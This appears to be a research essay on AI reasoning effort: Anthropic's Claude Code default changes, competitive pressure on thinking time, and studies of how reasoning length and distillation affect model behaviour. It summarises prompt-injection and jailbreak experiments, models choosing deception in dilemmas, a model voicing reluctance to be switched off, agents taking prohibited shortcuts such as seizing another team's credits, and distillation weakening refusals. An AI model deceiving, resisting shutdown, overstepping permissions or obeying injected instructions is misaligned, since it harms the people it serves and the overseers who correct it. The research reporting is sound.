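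Users often complained about the kind of shortcut in the refund example. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis that appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away. It also made more mistakes, needed more correction and tended to stop too early. She linked these changes to Claude thinking less.

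The cut in the default can't explain all of the change Laurenzo reported, which began in late February, before the cut. Opus 4.6 had come with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how much it reasons about each task, so the amount could vary even at a fixed setting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the effort to its maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive.

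Two other changes may account for some of these experiences. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for past edits are available at each later step. Anthropic also caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If the user is away for long, the cache expires, and the model has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns. From 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour.

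A bug made Claude Code keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message during a task, Claude Code deleted even the reasoning behind that task. The model became forgetful and made odd choices of tools. The conversation still contained its earlier edits but not the reasons for them, so the model had little basis for judging whether they still made sense.

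The error probably also used up more of users' allowances than the deletion was meant to save. Each deletion altered the conversation, so the cached version no longer matched and the model had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the error on 10 April. The error had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle.

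The last change limited visible text. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in final answers unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on 20 April. The drop was small, but in combination with other changes the instruction did more damage than the earlier tests had suggested. One possible explanation is that a model works out what to do next in the text it writes between tool uses, as GPT-5.5 Instant worked through the algebra problem in its answer.

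Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company told Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*) that it had adjusted the default, but denied doing so because of a lack of computing power or the needs of its forthcoming model, Mythos. A spokesperson also said publicly that Anthropic doesn't degrade its models to serve demand better.

There were grounds for the suspicion. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, that the service had suffered a series of outages, and that the company had tightened usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, but that is a competitor's opinion. None of this shows that a shortage determined the default. Anthropic raised the default again while demand was still high,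 which would have been hard to do without spare capacity.

Cost may still have played a part, despite the denial. Cherny attributed the lower default to user complaints about how many tokens Claude consumed per task, and Anthropic's own account mentions users' usage limits. Companies set such limits because computation is expensive. Users who ask for a lower default to make their allowance last longer are therefore responding to the cost of computation, even if nobody at Anthropic chose the default to save chips.

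### Users, requests and tokens

Altman's 7% is the share of users who used a reasoning model at least once that day. The share of requests that went to one could be much lower. For example, if the router had sent 2% of all messages to a reasoning model at random, a user who sent four messages would have had about an 8% chance of having at least one answered by a reasoning model.

The largest public data set comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens in early 2025 and more than half by late that year. This share includes users' prompts and the visible answers, so it doesn't measure how many tokens the models used for reasoning.

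An invented example shows how far such measures can diverge. Ten people each send ten requests to an AI in one day. Nine of them chat with a fast model, using 700 tokens a request including the prompt. Three of these nine each use a Think button once, which adds 3,000 reasoning tokens to that request. The tenth person runs a coding agent on a reasoning model, using 20,000 tokens a request, of which 500 are reasoning.

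| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who use reasoning at least once | 40% |
| Requests that involve reasoning | 13% |
| Tokens in requests that involve reasoning | 78% |
| Reasoning tokens among all tokens | 5% |

The programmer's requests account for most of the tokens because a coding agent repeatedly sends long files to the model. Programming also dominates on OpenRouter, where its share of tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to over half by late that year. Its prompts there routinely exceed 20,000 tokens.

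Aubakirova and colleagues don't report what share of tokens were used for reasoning, but their averages let us estimate its upper limit. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter had a prompt of about 6,000 tokens and an output of about 400, including any reasoning. Reasoning therefore made up at most about 6% of all tokens. Although most tokens went through reasoning models, fewer than 7% of requests can have involved reasoning as long as in the earlier worked example. If one request in fifteen had produced 6,000 tokens of output and the rest none, the average would already have been 400.

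Token shares and averages can't establish Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion that the median request is now part of an agent's loop of planning and using tools, because a minority of very long requests would produce the same numbers. Their data also come from developers who chose a model themselves and mostly paid by the token. People who use the ChatGPT app appear in the data only if they also use OpenRouter. Average outputs nearly tripled between early 2024 and November 2025, when the data end, so the ceiling has probably risen since.

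### Does competition reduce thinking?

A company that makes its users wait may lose them to one that doesn't. Users notice a delay at once but may discover a mistake in the answer much later or never. If WIRED's source was right, ChatGPT lost users to faster rivals within four months of the router's launch. OpenAI has also added an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the model's thinking short. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interprets the unlimited free chats of August 2026 as an attempt to keep users from leaving for rivals, and unlimited chats are easier to offer if each one is cheap to serve.

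The importance of the cost of reasoning depends on the model. If a billion people each sent ten messages a week and OpenAI added 1,000 reasoning tokens to every one, the extra tokens would cost about $52 million a month at Luna's list price of $1.20 per million output tokens. Nolan reports that OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month in early 2026, so this would have been less than 3% of revenue. At $20 per million, the price of a leading model, it would have been more than 40%. The cost of reasoning is therefore a strong reason to give free users a small model, but a weaker reason to withhold reasoning once they have one. OpenAI lets them use Think without limit, so it seems to have accepted at least part of that cost, though it may also expect few of them to press the button.

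Experience suggests that few users will change the default. Under 1% of free users chose a reasoning model on a given day when they had to select one themselves. Programmers are more used to changing settings, yet most Claude Code users stayed at medium effort after Anthropic had told them in several ways that they could raise it. When Nolan wrote in April, Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop version or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't change the default at all. Whoever sets the default therefore decides how much thinking most people get, and a company under pressure to respond faster or cut costs can lower it without stopping users from choosing more.

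Competition also pushed companies to offer more thinking, which weakens this argument. ChatGPT Plus subscribers protested against a limit of 200 reasoning messages a week, and OpenAI soon raised it fifteenfold. Claude Code's users, who were some of Anthropic's most valuable customers, asked for more thinking, and Anthropic provided it although it made the product slower. Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, even though this would use more tokens and mean longer waits. Nolan thought the anger over Claude's performance could endanger the company's growth just as it hoped to go public.

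Unlike most people who chat, programmers often find out soon that an answer is bad, because the program doesn't run or a colleague rejects the change. They can also leave an agent to work while they do something else, so its thinking takes less of their time. OpenAI seems to treat programmers and chat users as separate markets. It did not put the version of Sol that it tuned for everyday chat in August into Codex or into Work, its agent for office tasks. It also left GPT-6.2 out of both when that model arrived in Chat.

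A low default would also do little harm if the model reliably thought for longer on hard questions. The router was meant to do this by switching between models, and Claude's adaptive thinking does it within one model. The results so far are mixed. Paying ChatGPT users kept the router, and in June 2026 OpenAI still let users turn automatic switching on or off. But free users lost the router, and the complaints about Claude arose while adaptive thinking was in use. Adapting the effort also still leaves a wait, concentrated on the hardest questions, which took minutes when the router sent them to a reasoning model.

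This evidence suggests that competition lowers the default amount of thinking where users are waiting for an answer whose quality is hard to judge, and can raise it where customers pay and notice mistakes. Two companies are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry, and the defaults at Google and Meta may differ. Still, most people use these systems through chat, where competition favours speed.

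### Telling pressure from preference

Users may like quick answers. If so, a product that thinks only briefly by default gives them what they want, and even a company without rivals would have reason to offer it. Competitive pressure, by contrast, leads a company to offer less thinking than its users would choose if they could see the full benefit of extra thinking.

A simple formula separates the two. Suppose that after $t$ seconds of thinking, one more second improves the answer by an amount worth $k/t$ cents, so that each second helps less than the one before. Waiting costs the user $w$ cents a second and the tokens cost $c$. It is best to stop when another second is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

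$$t=\frac{k}{w+c}.$$

If users feel the whole wait but notice only a share $q$ of the improvement, a company that competes for their approval will stop at $t=qk/(w+c)$ instead. For the table, $k$ is 50 and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, or 1.67 cents a second. The model generates 75 tokens a second at $20 per million, which costs 0.15 cents a second.

| Situation | Share of improvement noticed | Thinking time |
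|---|---|---|
| Agent works in the background | All | 333 seconds |
| User waits, tokens are free | All | 30 seconds |
| User waits and pays for tokens | All | 28 seconds |
| User waits and pays for tokens | Half | 14 seconds |

In this invented example, the value of the user's time can explain most of the gap in thinking time between a chat assistant and a background agent. A user who could see the full improvement from longer thinking would accept that reduction, but not the last one, from 28 to 14 seconds. A company whose customers can't easily leave could let its model think for 28 seconds, while one with a faster rival might not risk it.

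Low use of the Think button is therefore weak evidence of a preference for speed, because people may not know what they would gain from the slower answer. A better test would show users the quick and slow answers to their own questions, with the time each took and any errors pointed out. If they still chose the quick setting, their preference would be informed, but it would reflect only their own interests. The refund example also involved losses to the shop's customers.

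Another test is to look at users who can't easily switch, such as employees, who often have to use the assistant their employer has bought. If an AI company gave them longer thinking than it gave free users for the same kind of question, with the same model and the same wait, that would suggest that the risk of losing users keeps the free default short. The comparison would have to account for the fact that employers pay and free users don't. A default that changed soon after a rival released a faster product would also suggest that competition for users matters, while one that rose and fell with the load on the data centres would suggest that cost does.

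The token allowance of December 2026 provides a natural experiment because using a higher effort level in chat now reduces what a subscriber has left for Codex, which it didn't do before. If the use of higher levels falls sharply, subscribers had wanted the extra thinking, but not enough to give up some of their Codex allowance. If it hardly changes, most of them were already choosing by the wait and the quality of the answer. However, OpenAI is bringing the functions of Work into the main chat at the same time, which could also affect the levels people use by changing what they ask for.

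The two changes to Claude Code's default effort come closest to testing whether users keep a default out of habit. Most users kept medium effort when it was the default, which could mean that they preferred speed or that they were reluctant to change the settings. The default has been high since 7 April 2026. If most users have kept that too, they were mainly accepting whatever Anthropic chose, but if many have switched back to medium, they wanted the faster answers.

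## What changes when the same model thinks less?

When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, users got less thinking from the same model. Researchers have compared the same model with more and less thinking under controlled conditions, looking at how well it performs and whether it lies, resists manipulation or accepts being switched off. A model that behaves differently when it thinks less may still have the same aim but pursue it less skilfully.

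### What extra thinking adds to ability

How much accuracy a model loses by thinking less depends heavily on the task. When ORBIT, the model with four reasoning lengths, switched to its shortest mode, it lost far more accuracy in competition mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. Competition problems need many steps that build on one another, while many MMLU-Pro questions probably depend on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

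The benefit also shrinks as the thinking gets longer. *s1* (2025), an early study of this relationship, brought one model to 57% on the 2024 AIME with about 7,300 thinking tokens, but found that the gains from longer thinking eventually flatten. Up to that point, more thinking can partly make up for a model's smaller size. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites studies in which small models that used their computation well sometimes outperformed much larger ones.

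AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, combined a neural network with tree search. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The network alone reached 3,055, so it would almost never have beaten the full program. But training had made the network alone nearly as strong as an earlier version of AlphaGo with search, which was rated 3,144 and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

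In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. But when it rated several moves as certain to win, its predictions didn't indicate which would end the game soonest, so it sometimes made no progress and failed to win. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

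### When more thinking makes the answer worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One question is how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. The answer to every question of this type is two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning.

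In another task, Opus 4 had to guess students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, and without reasoning the model relied mainly on them. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by setting a budget or by letting a model answer each question five times and comparing its shortest answers with its longest. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. There was no such drop when the researchers set budgets. Comparing short and long answers may exaggerate the harm of longer reasoning, because a model is likely to write more when it is already confused.

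On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the harm seems to depend on misleading content in the prompt. Still, a quick response can be better than one the model reasoned about for longer, and a low effort setting does not by itself show that a model relies too much on fast learned policies.

### An effort setting that hardly changed the effort

Comparing effort settings is informative only if they change how much a model thinks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave 448 problems to two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort. The problems included sums, syllogisms and judgements about causes. They compared the length of each model's reasoning on each problem with the time people had needed.

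Models wrote more on problems that took people longer, and the effort setting made no visible difference to this pattern. The average correlation within each type of task, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Accuracy hardly changed either. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model divides its thinking between problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

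But on arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low, so there was little reason to expect the correlation to change. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, though they leaned towards no effect. The result may not hold for harder problems, where a low limit would cut the reasoning short.

This study measures how long a model reasons about problems that don't involve choosing between goals, so it isn't evidence about values. A model that wanted to please its user and one that wanted a high score could both write more on the harder problems.

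### Resisting manipulation

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking helps a model follow a rule when someone tries to make it do otherwise. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, where the attacker could write anything to try to make it answer wrongly.

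One attack filled this space with examples of wrong answers, which exploits the tendency of language models to continue a pattern. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended to zero as the model thought for longer. Thinking seems to have overridden this stored tendency. In most settings, the success rate also tended to zero with more thinking when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read.

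Forty human testers tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much thinking it was doing. They collected 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of thinking and tried each attack at the other four.

| Level of thinking | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
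| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the middle levels are hard to tell apart because there were so few attacks. Even at the highest level, the testers succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

Extra thinking helped little where the rule was unclear. An automated attacker reworded harmful requests to hide their purpose, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues explain that answering the reworded request often didn't clearly break the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one.

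In these experiments, then, thinking for longer mostly improves the model's ability. The model is supposed to follow the same rule at every level of effort, and it does so more reliably when it thinks for longer. A model that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page has made a serious mistake, but it hasn't necessarily adopted the attacker's aim. Attackers can still exploit low effort. The researchers found a prompt that made the models think less, which made them easier to mislead, although o1-preview resisted it much better than o1-mini.

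Later studies found limits to the benefit. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit for smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a model that reads images as well as text. More thinking barely protected it against manipulated images until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. Thinking can help a model use what it learned in training, but it may not be able to substitute for that training.

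### Honesty

Suppose your manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth would cost you a raise. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave dilemmas like this to open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. They varied how much honesty would cost, in this example from $1,000 to $100,000. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from one to 64.

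Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, though less often when being honest meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but its low, medium and high reasoning settings gave almost the same results.

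Yuan and colleagues found evidence against the obvious explanation, that the models think of good arguments for honesty. They gave another model the reasoning with the decision cut off and asked it to predict the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest, but when the choice was deceptive it was right about 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, whichever way the decision went.

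They propose that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the network's activations turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Reasoning would work in a similar way, by shifting the model's response until it settles on its usual, honest one. If so, thinking returns the model to a stored disposition that the quick answer had missed, rather than replacing that disposition with a fresh judgement.

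Random redrawing alone would produce some of this imbalance. If a model is honest 80% of the time, redrawing its answers at random would turn 80% of the deceptive ones honest but only 20% of the honest ones deceptive. The researchers also tracked which option the model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning. It stayed with the deceptive option for shorter stretches than with the honest one, even when its final answer was deceptive. Their account explains this better than random redrawing does.

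The experiment measures which option a model recommends, and a model might act differently when it is under pressure to finish a job. If the result also holds in that setting, removing reasoning entirely could make a product somewhat less honest without changing its weights. Longer reasoning also tends to be easier to monitor for misbehavior, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), but it takes more computation.

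### Self-preservation and deception

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about behavior that could matter for the safety of advanced AI, including one set on how the models feel about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% of the time with long reasoning. The rate rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

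Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to reply that an AI has no sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often reported some reluctance to be switched off, usually because it could then no longer help people, and wrote that it was unsure whether this preference was real or simulated. The quick denial may be a learned stock answer that hides a disposition, which longer reasoning reveals. Or the reasoning may create the reluctance, since writing at length about one's own feelings easily leads to claiming some. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and what a model writes about being switched off may not match what it would do.

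Most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy results. The researchers analysed this set in detail because its trends were unusually clear, but with so many combinations of models and questions, a few clear trends are likely to appear by chance. The result is a good reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, but weak evidence that thinking generally increases their tendency towards self-preservation.

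A small experiment in *Lies We Can See* (2026) shows how changing a model's reasoning effort can change its behavior while its aim stays the same. AI agents played a game in which an imposter tries to kill the other players while they complete missions. When GPT-5-mini played the imposter, raising its reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% (five of 24 matches). In its plans at high effort, it repeatedly put off attacking until there would be no witnesses, and the other players carried on with their missions in the meantime.

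The model attacked less often when it thought, but its plans still called for killing when a safer opportunity came. The lower number of attacks therefore doesn't show that thinking made the model less aggressive. The researchers treat this as an exploratory result for a single model.

### Making a familiar means useless

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model pursues a means out of habit. A researcher could do so by adapting the devaluation test, in which an animal can keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The researcher would disable a means that the model has learned to use, tell the model that it no longer works, and count how often the model still pursues it at each effort level.

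For the coding agent, the researcher could replace the test program with one that always reports a pass, and explain this in the prompt. If the agent still offered the passing tests as evidence at low effort but wrote its own check at high effort, it would have a stored response that thinking can override. The researcher has to tell the agent about the change, since it might otherwise trust the tests only because it doesn't know they no longer work.

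*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that written reasoning sometimes makes language models more goal-directed and sometimes less. But no one seems to have published a full devaluation test of a language model at several effort levels.

The closest evidence is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal in a small maze. When a locked door blocked the path, it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, and the model could see the whole maze, so it had the information to work out that the key was useless.

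The researchers suspect the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would be a cached disposition, but a fairly weak one, since the model still reached the goal in 99% of runs. The model may also have picked up some keys because it misread the maze. In ordinary mazes without keys, the researchers decoded a rough map from the model's activations. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

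The experiment with the key doesn't compare effort levels, but the researchers raised the effort to high in a harder version of the maze, where fog hid the unexplored parts. The model still retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and rarely with what it had already tried. More thinking may therefore fail to correct a habit if the model doesn't use it to reconsider the plan.

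In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team. In the two versions of each job that permitted the shortcut, the agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in only one when it was useless. In a third version, the shortcut was prohibited but was the only way to finish the job, and they took it in 37 of 210 runs.

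These agents responded strongly to whether a shortcut was useful, as a system without a blind habit should. But nobody had trained them to use these particular shortcuts, so they may have had little habit to expose. The eight versions of each job differ in permission, monitoring and stakes, among other things, but not in reasoning effort.

Asking models what they value doesn't show whether they value a situation as a means or as an end, either. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. As models improved, their preferences among the situations increasingly matched the value of the outcomes that followed. We would expect this if models value a situation for what it leads to, but also if they have stored that value and now treat the situation as an end, the confusion that Marklund and colleagues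 describe. The two kinds of model would show different preferences only once the situation stopped leading to the good outcome.

An instrumental goal can also replace the original goal within a single session. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, agents worked for a period on an instrumental goal before the researchers checked whether they still followed the original goal from their instructions. The longer that period lasted, the further the agents drifted, and when asked, many stated the drifted goal as their own. This drift builds up in the conversation and needn't be stored in the weights. The longest sessions ran to over 140,000 tokens, so a test of cached dispositions should use short ones.

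To compare effort levels, researchers would need a measure that doesn't simply reflect how active the model is. At effort level $e$, let $u_e$ be the share of runs in which the model pursues the means when it is useful, and $d_e$ the share when it is useless. Let $b_e$ be the share in which it picks up a similar object that never had a use. One possible measure of habit is

$$H_e=\frac{d_e-b_e}{u_e-b_e}.$$

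This is 0 if the model drops the means as soon as it becomes useless and 1 if it carries on exactly as before. It is at most 0.17 for the key in the maze, and about 0.06 for the permitted shortcuts if $b_e$ is zero.

If $H_e$ is high at low effort and falls with more thinking, the model relies on a stored response that it can correct. If $H_e$ stays high even though the model can explain why the key is useless, the next step is to put the key somewhere the model has never had to reach, because only a model that has come to value the key for its own sake would have a reason to look for a new way to get it.

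Extending the maze experiment in this way would take few runs. If more thinking halved the share of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B picks up the useless key, from 17% to 8.5%, about 240 runs at each effort level would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

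## Which dispositions does a distilled model take from its teacher?

Distillation changes a model's weights, so researchers have to compare the student with its teacher and with the model it was before training. Suppose a coding agent used to check what the tests cover but stopped after training on a teacher's transcripts. It may have copied a teacher that never checks, but any further training might also have caused the change. Training a copy of the original model on the same tasks without a teacher helps distinguish these explanations.

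### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, but distillation can weaken these refusals even when the training tasks are harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each from a larger model in its own family. The students trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, learning partly from the answers in the dataset and partly from their teachers' probabilities for each token.

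The researchers then gave the students harmful requests from four public test sets and used automated judges to count how often the students complied. The table shows the test set with the largest increase in compliance for each student.

| Student | Test set | Before training | After distillation | Same data, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
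| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Gemma and Qwen became just as compliant when trained without a teacher as with one, so their new behavior on these tests did not necessarily come from the teacher. Llama complied much more often after distillation than after ordinary training, so the teacher's probabilities probably contributed to its compliance.

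These results are for training text in chat format, where special markers show whose turn it is. When the researchers presented the same tasks as plain text, the rate after distillation was only 19.2% for Gemma and 17.8% for Qwen, though it still reached 29.8% for Llama. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to these markers, and that training on harmless chats weakens this link. A new aim would poorly explain the results for Gemma and Qwen, because the tasks were the same in both formats.

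All the students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the result is

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, changing it directly means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. With $r=8$, as in this study, $B$ and $A$ contain only about 66,000 between them. Budathoki and colleagues expect similar damage when a developer trains all the weights, but they didn't test this.

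### Copying refusals without the reasoning

Training on a careful teacher's refusals can also make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini answer about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages. They trained three student models on its final answers and tested them on 3,150 other prompts, including some in languages missing from the training data.

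The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Training raised Gemma 2 2B's rate from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this could easily be chance. Gemma's increase doesn't depend on LoRA, since training all its weights still raised its rate to 19.8%.

Zhang and colleagues blame the damage partly on what they call boundary answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive topic carefully instead of refusing. Another model classified 33% of the training answers as boundary cases and 57% as simple refusals. When the students trained only on simple refusals, Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before training. Gemma's was 12.0%, still more than twice its original rate.

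A student may therefore copy a response without the reasoning that limited it. To write a boundary answer, o1-mini has to work out how much of a request it can safely address. The students saw only the answer, so they could learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar explanation, but they didn't test it by training other students on both the reasoning and the answers. General damage to the students' abilities may also have contributed, because all three got worse at school mathematics, and removing the boundary answers didn't prevent that.

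### Willingness and discrimination

A student that refuses fewer harmful requests may have become more willing to answer everything, or worse at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, give a formula that separates these changes. Let $R$ be the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and $S$ the share of hazardous requests that it refuses. Its ability to discriminate is

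$$K=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}+\ln\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

Here is an invented example of a student before training and two ways it could change.

| | Ordinary requests answered | Hazardous requests refused | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 95% | 5.9 |
| More willing to answer | 99% | 78% | 5.9 |
| Worse at discriminating | 95% | 78% | 4.2 |

Both changed students would score the same on a test with only hazardous requests. But the developer could fix the more willing student by making it a little more cautious overall, whereas the same change would make the other student refuse many more ordinary requests. Du and colleagues checked the formula against published data from a model with an adjustable refusal threshold, and $K$ stayed close to 3.5 as the threshold changed.

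Budathoki and colleagues' student models may have changed in different ways. In Gemma, the gap between the activations for harmful and harmless requests shrank by about half after distillation in the chat format, which suggests that the model became worse at telling them apart. Llama's gap shrank by only 9%, but its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench more than tripled, so it may mainly have become more willing to answer them.

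The formula is more useful for measuring a change than for predicting one. In Du and colleagues' theory, a teacher that distinguishes well between ordinary and hazardous requests should improve its student, yet o1-mini refused reliably and its students got worse. The theory has no category for requests on the boundary between the two.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

Distillation can affect other dispositions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four students that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models of the same families and sizes.

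For toxicity, each model continued the opening of an offensive text, and a classifier scored the continuation from 0 to 100. For stereotyping, each model said whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement, and another model judged the answer. The privacy test gave each model personal details of five people, such as email addresses, and asked for one of those details. Lower figures are better on every measure.

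| Measure | Ordinary chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Private details disclosed, no examples given | 86.30% | 81.47% |
| Disclosed after three examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |
| Disclosed after three examples of disclosing | 96.53% | 49.70% |

Distilled reasoning models stayed much closer to the ordinary models on toxicity than reasoning models trained directly on written reasoning or by reinforcement learning. Those trained on written reasoning scored 41.93%, and those trained by reinforcement learning scored 31.37%.

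Results varied widely between the students behind these averages. The toxicity baseline includes a fifth chat model that matches none of the four students. Without it, the baseline is 20.0%, almost the same as the students' average, but toxicity rose by more than 11 points in two students and fell by 5 and 17 points in the other two. Nearly all the extra stereotyping came from the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters. It gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the chat model of its size. No other student differed from its counterpart by more than a point.

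The distilled models were less willing than the ordinary models to answer some kinds of question and more willing to answer others, so a general tendency to refuse may not explain their better privacy results. They refused to judge 32% of simple moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.5%. But they refused 8% of questions about events after their training, where refusing was usually right, compared with 25% for the ordinary models. They also handled 20% of harmful requests safely, compared with 80%.

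Kini and colleagues didn't include DeepSeek-R1 in these tests, and their chat models may not be the ones the students started from. So their figures show how two groups of models differ, but not which differences the students took from their teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instruct the teacher to love wolves and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

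Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

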